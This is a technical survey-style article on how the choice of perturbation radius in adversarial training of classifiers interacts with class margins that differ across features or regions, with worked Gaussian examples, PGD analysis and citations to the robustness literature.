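# Sensitivity to the perturbation radius in adversarial training when class margins differ across input dimensions

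## The perturbation radius and the margin in adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input. It is usually applied to image classifiers, because a change too small for a person to notice can make them mislabel an image they had labeled correctly. During training, an algorithm alters each example within a set limit to make the model do as badly as possible, and the model then learns from the altered example with its original label. The limit is a distance called the perturbation radius, or ε (epsilon). Practitioners usually pick one ε and apply it to every example and every input feature.

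Suppose a classifier distinguishes sound bearings from worn ones using two sensor readings. The first reading is +5 for a sound bearing and −5 for a worn one, except that one bearing in twenty shows the wrong sign. The second is always +0.5 for sound and −0.5 for worn. With ε = 0.4, no perturbation during training can flip the sign of either reading, so the model can classify every bearing correctly using only the second. But an attacker who can shift that reading by one unit can then make the model misclassify every bearing. With ε = 4, the second reading can take either sign during training, so the model does best using only the first. It then withstands shifts of four units on nineteen bearings out of twenty, but misclassifies the twentieth even without an attack.

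When two features have very different margins, using a single perturbation radius for both has drawbacks whether the radius is small or large. Researchers have tried to address this by setting a separate radius for each example or each feature, and by stopping perturbations at the decision boundary.

### The objective and the attack

The standard form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

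$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its label and θ is the model's parameters. L is the loss, which is higher when the model's answer is worse. S is the perturbation set, the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to x. The inner problem is to find the change in S that raises the loss most, with the parameters held fixed. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters to lower the loss on those worst cases. In practice, training alternates between the two, attacking a batch of examples and then updating the model before moving to the next batch. ε enters the formula only through S, and the formula keeps the label y for x + δ even if y is no longer correct.

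For a neural network the inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so most people approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step looks like this:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t},\,y))\big)$$

For each input coordinate, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function removes the gradient's size, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then returns the result to the perturbation set. For the most common set, this means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε.

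On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses the customary settings of ε = 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. (Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε allows a change of eight levels of brightness.) If the perturbation starts at zero and the gradient pushes a pixel value upward at every step, the perturbation reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 10/255, and the projection brings it back to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the allowed set instead, but the effect is similar. A coordinate whose gradient keeps its sign ends up at the limit, whether or not the class margin along it is that large.

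In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) trace training on adversarial examples back to 2014 and treat the PGD version as standard. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, the best-known variant, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the error under attack into clean inputs that the model misclassifies and correctly classified inputs that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The TRADES loss has one term for accuracy on clean inputs and another that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, with a coefficient that sets the balance.

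### What a ball permits

The perturbation set is usually a ball of radius ε around the example, and its shape depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate. Its ball is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three, so every coordinate can change by the full ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Its ball is round, and a coordinate can change by the full ε only if all the others stay unchanged.

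The difference between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls is large in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and the customary ℓ2 radius is 128/255. An attacker could apply the whole perturbation to one coordinate and move it across half its range. A perturbation of the same ℓ2 size, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by only about 2.3/255, well under the 8/255 that the ℓ∞ ball allows for every coordinate. The two radii therefore can't be compared numerically. Both balls do treat all coordinates alike, unlike the boxes and ellipsoids that come from weighted norms.

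### Margins, accuracy and overlapping balls

*Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations* (Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues, 2022) defines the margin of an example as its distance to the nearest point of the model's decision boundary. This margin changes as the model trains. Class separation, the distance between examples of different classes, depends only on the data.

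Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack at a stated radius ε, which means the examples it gets right with a margin larger than ε. If an attack fails to find a perturbation that would cause an error, the measured robust accuracy is too high. Croce and Hein (2020) showed how often this happens in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and one that works without gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers in nearly every case, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce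 and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest attack possible.

All of this assumes that no perturbation within the radius changes the true class, which can be called the label-preservation assumption. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each input x, they define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class as judged by humans. The assumption holds at x as long as ε is below ε*(x). A single ε satisfies it across a dataset only if it is below the smallest ε*(x) in that dataset.

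A first check on the radius ε is to compare it with the distances between training examples of opposite classes. If two such examples are more than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them are disjoint, because a point in both balls would be at most ε from each example. If they are 2ε apart or closer, the point halfway between them lies in both balls, and the model is trained to give that point two different labels. In the bearing example, the closest bearings of opposite classes have the same first reading and differ by one unit in the second, so their balls meet once ε reaches 0.5.

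Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, take half the smallest class separation as the natural radius for a dataset. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that if all opposite-class examples are at least 2r apart, some classifier gives the right label everywhere within r of every example. The proof does not provide a method for training that classifier.

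A perturbation can change an example's true label even when the balls around examples of different classes are disjoint, because the true boundary between classes can run much closer to an example than the nearest example of another class in the data. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Yang and colleagues measured a smallest ℓ∞ separation between classes of 0.737 in the training set, so balls of radius 0.3 around training digits of different classes do not overlap. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the digit in 100 test images within that radius, human labellers agreed on a new digit for 21% of them. With perturbations made by hand, the figure was 26%, and it rose to 88% at radius 0.4. They also tested a model that provably keeps the original label for 87% of test images under any perturbation up to 0.4. Its labels matched the human labellers'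 on only 12% of the handmade images, because it kept the original label after the digit had changed.

The CIFAR-10 evidence is thinner but supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a small human study that about 10% of images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their labels, although the smallest class separation that Yang and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 is more than three times 2ε. The radius also has an absolute ceiling for pixel values. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

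### Margins that vary with direction and margins that vary with place

A single ε can fit badly in two different ways. One is that the margin depends on direction, as it does for the bearings. For every bearing, the classes are ten units apart along the first reading and one unit apart along the second, so a perturbation set that is long in the first direction and thin in the second would suit all of them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known example of this kind, with one strong feature and many weak ones that a modest ℓ∞ perturbation can reverse.

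Place-dependent margins differ between examples. Two rows of points, one per class, might have a gap between them that is 0.2 wide at the left end and 4 wide at the right. Near the left end, the balls around the two classes' points overlap once ε reaches 0.1, while at the right end balls of that radius fill a twentieth of the gap. A round ball would work at either end, but its radius would have to increase from left to right. Pagliardini and colleagues made a two-dimensional dataset like this, called the Narrow Corridor.

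The term "non-isotropic" is ambiguous. It literally means "not the same in every direction", which fits the bearings, but Pagliardini and colleagues use it for distances that change from one part of the input space to another, which fits the corridor. Readers have to check a paper's construction to see which meaning applies, and the two problems need different remedies. Giving each bearing its own round ball would not fix the mismatch between the two readings, and a fixed box with unequal sides would be too large at one end of the corridor or too small at the other. Real data can have both problems.

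### One symbol, two jobs

At test time, ε is part of the threat model, which specifies what the attacker can do. Croce and Hein define the threat model as the set of inputs within distance ε of the original. A robust accuracy is therefore meaningless without its norm and radius, and raising ε makes the test harder without changing the model. What an attacker can do depends on the application, and Tsipras and colleagues call the choice of the right perturbation set "a domain specific question".

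During training, ε is a setting like the learning rate, and the best value is the one that gives the best results on the chosen test. Most papers use the same ε for training and testing. The survey by Bai and colleagues shows how strongly convention influences the choice. Its CIFAR-10 results are mostly at 8/255, with some at 4/255 and 16/255, and its ImageNet results (larger photographs, many more classes) include radii of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

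Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, choose the training and test radii separately. They first fix the test radius for each dataset at the size where an ordinary random forest loses about 10% of its accuracy under attack, then tune the training radius along with the model's other settings. Results from Siedel and colleagues support this separation. On a two-dimensional dataset where half the class separation was 0.004, the model that did best on clean and lightly perturbed data was trained at a radius of 0.007. At high test radii, the best models were instead trained at or below the test radius. They used random noise rather than attacks, so the result may not carry over in detail to adversarial training.

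A larger training radius lowers clean accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), raising the radius from 4/255 to 16/255 reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.9% to 67.7% for the SORA method and from 87.4% to 61.2% for N-FGSM, another fast training method. This loss can also affect the choice of threat model. *FrameShield* (2025), which concerns the detection of unusual events in video, uses 0.5/255 for both training and testing because training at 1/255 or 2/255 was unstable and ruined clean performance. That is a sensible training radius, but using it for testing limits the attack to a strength at which training worked.

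## One radius when features separate the classes by different amounts

The bearings had almost no random variation, so a given radius left each sensor reading either fully usable or useless. Most measurements scatter around an average for their class, and a feature's usefulness depends on that scatter as well as on the distance between the averages. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, a short calculation gives the best possible classifier at any radius. A single ε reduces the distance between the averages by the same amount for every feature. This barely affects a feature whose averages are far apart, but it can make a feature whose averages are close together useless, even if the two are equally informative without the perturbation.

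### The best weights under attack

Suppose two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common. Feature i has mean μ_i > 0 in class +1 and mean −μ_i in class −1. Its standard deviation is σ_i in both classes, and the features are independent within each class. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight w_i and predicts the sign of the weighted sum.

Multiplying this sum by the label y gives a number that is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Its mean is Σ w_iμ_i and its variance is Σ w_i²σ_i². An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of ε can shift every feature by ε at once, which lowers the number by ε|w_i| per feature. A negative weight would count a feature against the class it indicates, so the best weights are all zero or positive. The robust accuracy is then

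$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A feature with μ_i below ε makes the numerator smaller and the denominator larger, so its best weight is zero. For the remaining features, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the weights that maximise the fraction:

$$w_i\ \propto\ \frac{\max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,\,0)}{\sigma_i^2}$$

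At ε = 0 this is the standard classifier, which has the best clean accuracy. As ε grows, the weight on each feature i shrinks, and it is zero once ε reaches μ_i, regardless of the scatter σ_i.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that these are the best linear weights when all features have the same variance. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) covers unequal variances, correlated features and any convex, symmetric perturbation set. It also proves that no classifier, including a neural network, can beat the best linear one on this data.

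The idea behind their proof is that the attacker shifts the two class averages towards each other, within the perturbation set, and the classifier then faces an ordinary problem with the shifted averages. The most damaging shift leaves the averages as close together as possible, measured in standard deviations. With independent features and an ℓ∞ ball, this shift moves each feature's average towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if it is closer than that, which gives the formula above. If features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, the attacker has to choose the shifts for all features jointly, and the weights can no longer be worked out one feature at a time.

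Adversarial training minimises a loss rather than the number of errors, but in this model the same weights are best for both. Dobriban and colleagues show this for balanced classes and any strictly decreasing loss, such as the logistic loss. They assume equal variances, but the argument does not need that assumption, because a higher mean always lowers the loss for a given scatter of the weighted sum. So with unlimited data, adversarial training would arrive at these weights.

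### A worked example

In an example with two features, the narrow feature has class averages of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the wide feature has class averages of ±1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each feature's averages lie two standard deviations from zero, so either feature alone classifies 97.7% of examples correctly. Using both gives 99.8%. The standard classifier weights the narrow feature five times as heavily as the wide one because its values are on a smaller scale.

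Training with a uniform radius of 0.1 changes the weight ratio from 5:1 to about 2.8:1 but barely changes clean accuracy, which is 99.7%. At 0.15, clean accuracy is 99.3%. At 0.2, the classifier stops using the narrow feature and relies on the wide one alone, so clean accuracy falls to 97.7%. That is roughly one error in 44 examples, compared with one in 430 for the standard classifier. Raising the radius further does not change clean accuracy until ε reaches 1.0, when the classifier stops using the wide feature too and can only guess.

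Now suppose the training attack can move the narrow feature by 0.1 and the wide feature by 0.5. The same formula applies, with a separate radius ε_i for each feature. The weights are (0.2 − 0.1)/0.01 = 10 and (1.0 − 0.5)/0.25 = 2, a ratio of 5:1, and clean accuracy stays at 99.8%. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier without an attack and under both kinds of attack.

| Training | Weights (narrow : wide) | No attack | Attack of 0.2 on both features | Attack of 0.1 on narrow, 0.5 on wide |
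|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 : 1 | 99.8% | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| Uniform radius of 0.2 | 0 : 1 | 97.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% |
| Radii of 0.1 and 0.5 | 5 : 1 | 99.8% | 87.1% | 92.1% |

Under attack, uniform training is 7.4 points more accurate on the uniform test and 8.0 points less accurate on the unequal one. The best accuracies on those tests, 94.5% and 92.1%, are also the highest that any classifier could reach, according to Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem. The choice of training method therefore depends on what a real attacker could do to each feature.

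### Radii in proportion to the class gap

The first and last rows of the table are identical because training with radii of 0.1 and 0.5 produced the standard classifier. This happens whenever each radius is the same fraction c of its feature's average μ_i. Every numerator in the weight formula is then multiplied by 1 − c, so the ratios between the weights don't change.

The most natural remedy is to allow large perturbations where the classes are far apart and small ones where they are close. In this model, following that rule exactly gives the same classifier as training without adversarial perturbations. This classifier recovers the clean accuracy lost to the uniform radius, but it is again vulnerable to uniform attacks. Its robust accuracy of 92.1% looks like a gain only because the test perturbations changed along with the training perturbations. A claim that unequal radii are an improvement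 therefore needs evidence either that the new threat model is more realistic than the old one or that the classifier also does better on an unchanged test.

Unequal radii change the classifier if they are not proportional to the gaps between the classes. The classifier shifts weight away from a feature whose radius is a large share of its average and toward the others. This is desirable if, for example, an attacker can tamper with one of two sensors but not the other.

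Many practitioners use unequal radii without deciding to, because they often divide each feature by its standard deviation before training. A uniform radius on the rescaled features is unequal in the original units. In the worked example, a radius of one standard deviation is 0.1 for one feature and 0.5 for the other. A radius of c standard deviations removes every feature whose average is less than c standard deviations from zero. The choice of units therefore no longer affects which features are removed, but increasing c still removes weakly informative features first.

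Losing narrow features can greatly reduce clean accuracy. The worked example loses only 2.1 points because the wide feature classifies well by itself. The loss is larger if 100 weak features replace the narrow one, each with averages of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the wide feature also has a standard deviation of 1. Together, the 101 features classify 98.7% of clean examples correctly. A uniform radius of 0.2 removes all 100 weak features, and clean accuracy drops to 84.1%. This example is similar to the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, which also has one strong feature and many weak ones.

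The result about proportional radii also depends on the classes being equally common. If one class is rarer, the weights keep their ratios but the threshold between the classes moves. Dobriban and colleagues plot a case with equal variances in which the class averages are one standard deviation from zero, the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and ε is 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. The threshold from their formula is 0.69 for the standard classifier and 1.39 for the robust one, which is beyond the rare class's average. The share of rare-class examples classified correctly without any attack falls from 62% to 35%. Setting each feature's radius to half its average would also double the threshold.

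### Boxes and ellipses

A list of radii doesn't fully describe a perturbation set, because it doesn't specify whether the attacker can perturb every feature by its full radius at once. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) argue for unequal radii on practical grounds. For example, a malicious program stops working if some of its properties change. They write the general constraint as ‖Ωδ‖_p ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω rescales or mixes the features of the perturbation δ before the norm is taken.

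Suppose the limits are 0.5 on one feature and 0.8 on another. Separate limits form a box, so the attacker can reach a corner by moving both features by their full limits at once. A weighted ℓ2 norm with the same two radii gives an ellipse that touches the sides of the box but excludes the corners. Within the ellipse, an attacker who uses the same fraction of both limits can use at most 71% of each, or about 0.35 and 0.57.

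In the worked example, the best robust accuracy is 92.1% for the box with radii of 0.1 and 0.5, and 96.6% for an ellipse with the same radii. Two papers could therefore report the same radius for every feature and still test against attackers of quite different strength.

### The data's distance and the attacker's distance

The ellipse in the worked example has a radius of one standard deviation in each direction, so it has the same shape as the scatter of the data. Distance measured this way is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides out the variances and correlations of the data. The standard classifier is already the best one against an attacker whose perturbations are limited by this distance.

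Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain where adversarial vulnerability comes from by analysing two Gaussian classes and an attacker limited by ℓ2 distance. The natural measure for the data the classifier learns from is the Mahalanobis distance, and their theorem expresses the classifier's vulnerability as the mismatch between the two distances. In directions where the data varies little, a perturbation that is small in ℓ2 distance can be large in Mahalanobis distance.

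In the worked example, the average of class +1 is at 0.2 on the narrow feature and 1.0 on the wide one. The nearest point on the standard classifier's boundary is only 0.39 away in ℓ2 distance, and nearly all of that step is a change in the narrow feature. Measured in the data's standard deviations, the same step is 3.8 long. The shortest route by that measure heads straight toward the other class and is 2.8 standard deviations long, but its ℓ2 length is 1.02. An ℓ2 attacker can therefore cross the boundary in less than half the ℓ2 distance needed when heading toward the other class, by moving to a region where data almost never occur.

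The two directions are 67 degrees apart. Ilyas and colleagues note similar misalignment in practice, where the gradient of a standard model is often poorly aligned with the direction from one class to the other. They find that robust training in their model produces a classifier whose geometry combines that of the data with that of the attacker.

For independent features, Bhagoji and colleagues' general result makes the combination easy to see. The best weights against an ℓ2 ball are

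$$w_i\ \propto\ \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2+t}$$

where t is zero without an attack and grows with ε. The attack has the same effect on the weights as adding equal noise to every feature. This hurts the features with little scatter most, but it never removes one completely. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, the weight ratio in the worked example falls from 5:1 to 1.25:1. Clean accuracy goes down from 99.8% to 99.2%, and accuracy under the ℓ2 attack goes up from 91.7% to 96.4%. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 cost more because it removed the narrow feature, though radii in the two norms are not directly comparable.

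If all variances are equal, adding t to each changes only the overall scale. Dobriban and colleagues prove that in this case, with balanced classes, the standard classifier is also the most robust one at any ℓ2 radius below the distance from zero to a class average. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in these models therefore appears when the shape of the perturbation set doesn't match the data or when the classes are unbalanced, not whenever there is an attack.

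Using one radius can do more harm when there is a third class. Dobriban and colleagues also place three classes along a line, so that the middle class occupies a strip between the other two. If the strip is narrower than 2ε, an attacker can push any point in it across an edge, so predicting the middle class there is never robustly correct. The classifier does better to assign the strip to the neighbouring classes. The best classifier therefore either gives the middle class a strip at least 2ε wide or never predicts it, and a small change in the class proportions can switch it between the two.

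### Getting to the best weights

The formulas give the weights that training should reach, but not how it gets there. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) tracks adversarial training step by step for simple models with many features, whose variances may differ. The training method is stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, with the ℓ2 attack calculated exactly at every step.

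The most precise results are for least squares, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Adversarial training then behaves like ordinary training with a learning rate and a penalty on large weights that both adapt during training. If it converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance in every direction before computing the weights, which is the same kind of correction as the t in the formula above.

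Reaching the best weights is harder in adversarial training than in ordinary training. For standard least squares on noiseless data, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best ones. Sabelli shows that no constant rate guarantees this in adversarial training. He also compares two idealised ways of setting the rate. The first reduces the adversarial loss as much as possible at the next step, and the second makes the most progress towards the final weights. Unequal variances are one of the two main reasons the first falls behind. So when features differ a lot in scale, some of the apparent sensitivity to ε may be sensitivity to the learning rate. However, the theory doesn't cover ℓ∞ attacks or neural networks, and it can't be used to estimate how much of the sensitivity comes from the learning rate.

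### Which feature the radius favours

So far both features have been equally reliable, but often one of them is a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds, the background usually matches the type of bird, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on the background and then fail on a water bird photographed on land.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, model this with two Gaussian features, one that always agrees with the label and a shortcut that agrees only most of the time. They measure each feature's separability by the squared distance of its mean from zero in standard deviations, which is μ²/σ² for a one-dimensional feature. When the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the training data, ℓ∞ perturbations push the classifier towards whichever feature is more separable. This helps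 when the reliable feature is more separable and hurts when the shortcut is. When the shortcut agrees with the label less often, the perturbations reduce reliance on it over a wide range of separabilities.

Separability alone can't explain which features survive training with a uniform radius. In the worked example, both features have a separability of 4, but a uniform radius of 0.2 still removes the narrow one. If the narrow feature were reliable and the wide one a shortcut, uniform training could leave the classifier with only the shortcut, purely because of measurement scale.

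Wang and colleagues' simplified version of adversarial training is also a problem. They train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the training set once, and train a second classifier on the result. The attack therefore doesn't adapt as the classifier changes, and a radius ε larger than μ_i pushes the feature's averages past zero, so the second classifier associates the feature with the wrong class. In the worked example, at a radius of 0.3, clean accuracy is 68% with the simplified procedure and 97.7% with full adversarial training. Wang and colleagues did find that their conclusions held under standard adversarial training on synthetic data. The simplification looks safe when ε is below the smallest average, but doubtful when ε is above it.

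### Attacks that leave the evidence unchanged

The calculations above count every successful perturbation as a mistake by the classifier. But an attack on the narrow feature in the worked example can make an input from class +1 look much more like one from class −1. Arguably, a good classifier should change its answer in that case.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate the two cases. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer while leaving the true score, and with it the true probability of each class, exactly as it was. In a linear problem, such an attack has to move parallel to the true boundary. For an ℓ2 attack of radius ε, it exists if and only if

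$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \hat w_\perp\rVert_2\ \ge\ |\hat w\cdot x|$$

Here ŵ is the model's weight vector and ŵ_⊥ is its component perpendicular to the true weights. The right-hand side is the size of the model's score on the input x. The more closely the model's weights align with the true weights, the stronger an attack has to be, and if they align perfectly, no consistent attack exists. A similar condition holds for other norms.

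This test reverses the ranking of the classifiers in the worked example. The true score is five times the narrow feature plus the wide feature, which is also the standard classifier's score. No consistent attack can change that classifier's answer, so its accuracy stays at 99.8%, whereas it scored 87.1% on the ordinary test at radius 0.2. The classifier trained at a uniform radius of 0.2 uses only the wide feature. An attacker can lower the wide feature by 0.2 and raise the narrow feature by 0.04, which leaves the true score unchanged because 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. The attack on the wide feature is as strong as before, and this classifier's accuracy is 94.5%.

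Whether the ordinary test or the consistent test is fairer depends on what determines the true label. If someone tampers with the sensors on an undamaged bearing, the bearing is still undamaged, even if the readings make it look worn. Every perturbation then preserves the label, so the ordinary test is the right one. The label of a handwritten digit, however, should depend on the image. Even then, the consistent test is too lenient, because it excludes perturbations that change the true score slightly without changing the class. Vilucchio and colleagues treat their measure as a lower bound on the errors that label-preserving attacks can cause, and the ordinary robust error as the upper bound.

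The standard classifier's perfect score also assumes that it has learned the true weights, which it won't have done with limited data and many features. Vilucchio and colleagues calculate that, for a typical model with weight on many features and a fixed attack radius, the probability that a consistent attack exists approaches one as the number of features grows, unless the model matches the true weights perfectly. They suggest penalising large weights during training, using the norm that corresponds to the attack. Adversarial training on a linear model does something very similar, so the pressure that pulled the classifier away from the true weights in the worked example may well help when the weights are inaccurate to begin with.

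### When training data is limited

With limited data, the effect of a uniform radius on accuracy depends on the norm and the number of examples per feature. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, calculate clean and robust accuracy for two Gaussian classes with any shared covariance, when the numbers of examples and features are both large. They find that a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly even under attack when the ratio of examples to features is below a threshold, but not above it.

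Below the threshold, they observe that training against ℓ2 attacks has no effect on clean accuracy, while training against ℓ∞ attacks lowers it. An ℓ2 attack reduces every example's margin by the same amount, whichever direction the boundary faces, so the boundary with the largest margin before the attack still has the largest margin after it. An ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin more when the weights are spread over many features, so training against it favours boundaries that use only a few. Above the threshold, ℓ2 training improves clean accuracy, while ℓ∞ training first improves it and then lowers it as the radius grows. The radius at which the decline begins varies with the ratio of examples to features, so an ε that works well for one training set can work badly for a larger sample of the same data.

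Proportional radii neither helped nor hurt with unlimited data, but they may hurt when data is scarce, because they put the largest perturbations on the features that separate the classes best. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) shows how this can hurt in the extreme case where the attack changes only the informative feature. In the paper's model, that feature is exactly r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. All the other features are noise, and there are more of them than training examples.

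They prove that robust error rises steadily with the training radius. This holds at every test radius below r/2, so even a test attack identical to the training attack gives a worse result than no adversarial training. The learned weights show why:

$$\hat\theta\ \propto\ \big[\,r-2\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}},\ \ 2\tilde\gamma\,\tilde\theta\,\big]$$

The first entry, the weight on the informative feature, shrinks as the training radius ε_tr grows. The second entry holds the weights on the noise features. There are so many noise features that some combination of them will separate the training examples by chance. The unit vector θ̃ gives that combination, and γ̃ is its margin. Neither depends on ε_tr.

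In one of their synthetic set-ups, r is 12 and there are 50 training examples with 1,000 features. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the margin from noise alone is about 4.5. Without adversarial training, the informative feature and the noise combination get weights in the ratio 6 to 4.5, and a test attack of radius 4.5 causes an error of roughly 2%. Training at a radius of 4.5 changes the ratio to 1.5 to 4.5, so the classifier relies mainly on noise, and its error under the same attack rises to roughly 31%. It becomes less sensitive to changes in the informative feature only because it uses that feature so little.

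With unlimited data this couldn't happen, because the noise features would average zero and get no weight at any radius. The theorem requires more features than examples, and the full CIFAR-10 training set, with 50,000 images of 3,072 coordinates each, doesn't meet that condition. The theorem also requires an attack that concentrates on the signal. Clarysse and colleagues extend it to ℓ1 balls, where the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on a single feature. An ℓ∞ attack would also perturb the noise features, making them less useful to the classifier.

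They found the same pattern in neural networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, using an attack that masks a 2 × 2 patch of the image in black. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training on small subsets and a lower one on large subsets. It also gave a higher robust error when training images were scarce and other attacks obscured the object itself, such as darkening or motion blur on the birds in Waterbirds.

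## One radius when the gap between classes varies across the input space

The Gaussian calculations leave out place-dependent margins, since one straight boundary separates their two classes everywhere.

In a simple example, each input has two coordinates, a horizontal position and a height. On the left, in region A, the upper class lies at height 0.1 and the lower class at −0.1, a gap of 0.2. On the right, in region B, the classes lie at heights 1.0 and −1.0, a gap of 2.0. The regions are too far apart for any perturbation to move an input from one to the other. The best boundary runs along height 0 in both regions.

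| Training radius | Perturbed points in region A | Possible boundaries in region B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Meet at height 0 | Anywhere in a band 1.8 wide |
| 0.5 | End 0.4 past height 0, with their old labels | Anywhere in a band 1.0 wide |
| 1.0 | End 0.9 past height 0, with their old labels | Only at height 0 |

At ε = 0.1, training fixes the boundary in region A. In region B, the perturbed points reach only heights 0.9 and −0.9, so any boundary between those heights classifies them all correctly. A model could put its boundary at 0.9, a tenth of a unit from the upper class, and still have no error under the training attack.

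Training might also place the boundary midway between the classes without an attack. On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the largest margin, although Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) note in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that this can take exponentially many steps. Pagliardini and colleagues add that the guarantee does not extend to nonlinear models.

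Raising ε to 0.5 improves region B by narrowing the band to 1.0. In region A, the same radius moves upper-class points from 0.1 down to −0.4, well below the lower class, but training still labels them as upper class.

### Why the attack goes past the boundary

PGD maximises the loss against the original label, and that loss keeps rising after the input crosses the decision boundary. PGD therefore continues past the boundary, whereas an attack meant only to cause a misclassification could stop as soon as it succeeded.

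Suppose the model in region A gives each input a score of ten times its height and predicts the upper class when the score is positive. With the logistic loss, an upper-class point at height 0.1 has a loss of 0.31. The loss rises to 0.69 at the boundary, 1.31 at −0.1 and 4.02 at −0.4. The slope also gets steeper, from 2.7 at the starting point to 5 at the boundary and 9.8 at −0.4, but PGD uses only its sign, which is the same on both sides of the boundary. With a step size of 0.05, the first two steps take the point to the boundary and the next eight take it to −0.4, where it reaches the perturbation limit of 0.5.

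This procedure does not depend on where the boundary is. Pagliardini and colleagues instead base their alternative attack on a measure of the model's uncertainty, which peaks at the boundary. They also ran PGD on CIFAR-10 photographs with no limit on the radius, using 1,000 steps of 0.001, and found that it could make the content unrecognisable to a person. So the attack can go past the true class boundary in images as well, though no one would train with an unlimited radius.

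### Oscillation and collapse

Suppose region A has its own model, which training refits completely after each attack at ε = 0.5. The first model is correct and predicts the upper class above height 0. The attack moves the upper class down to −0.4 and the lower class up to 0.4. The model that best fits these points reverses the first model's predictions, so it misclassifies every clean point in the region.

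Under this reversed model, moving an upper-class point up increases its loss. The next attack therefore moves the upper class to 0.6 and the lower class to −0.6. Both classes are then on their correct sides, so refitting restores the correct model. Clean accuracy in region A alternates between 100% and 0% for as long as training continues.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that linear models can behave this way. They treat training as a game in which the attacker and the learner each respond optimally to the other's last move. If ε is at least as large as a feature's average distance from zero, a nonzero weight on that feature becomes zero or changes sign in the next round. They also show that the weights never converge if there are enough such features, ε is more than twice that distance for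 each of them, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. Their margins vary by feature rather than by region, but region A is a close match if the model can fit it separately.

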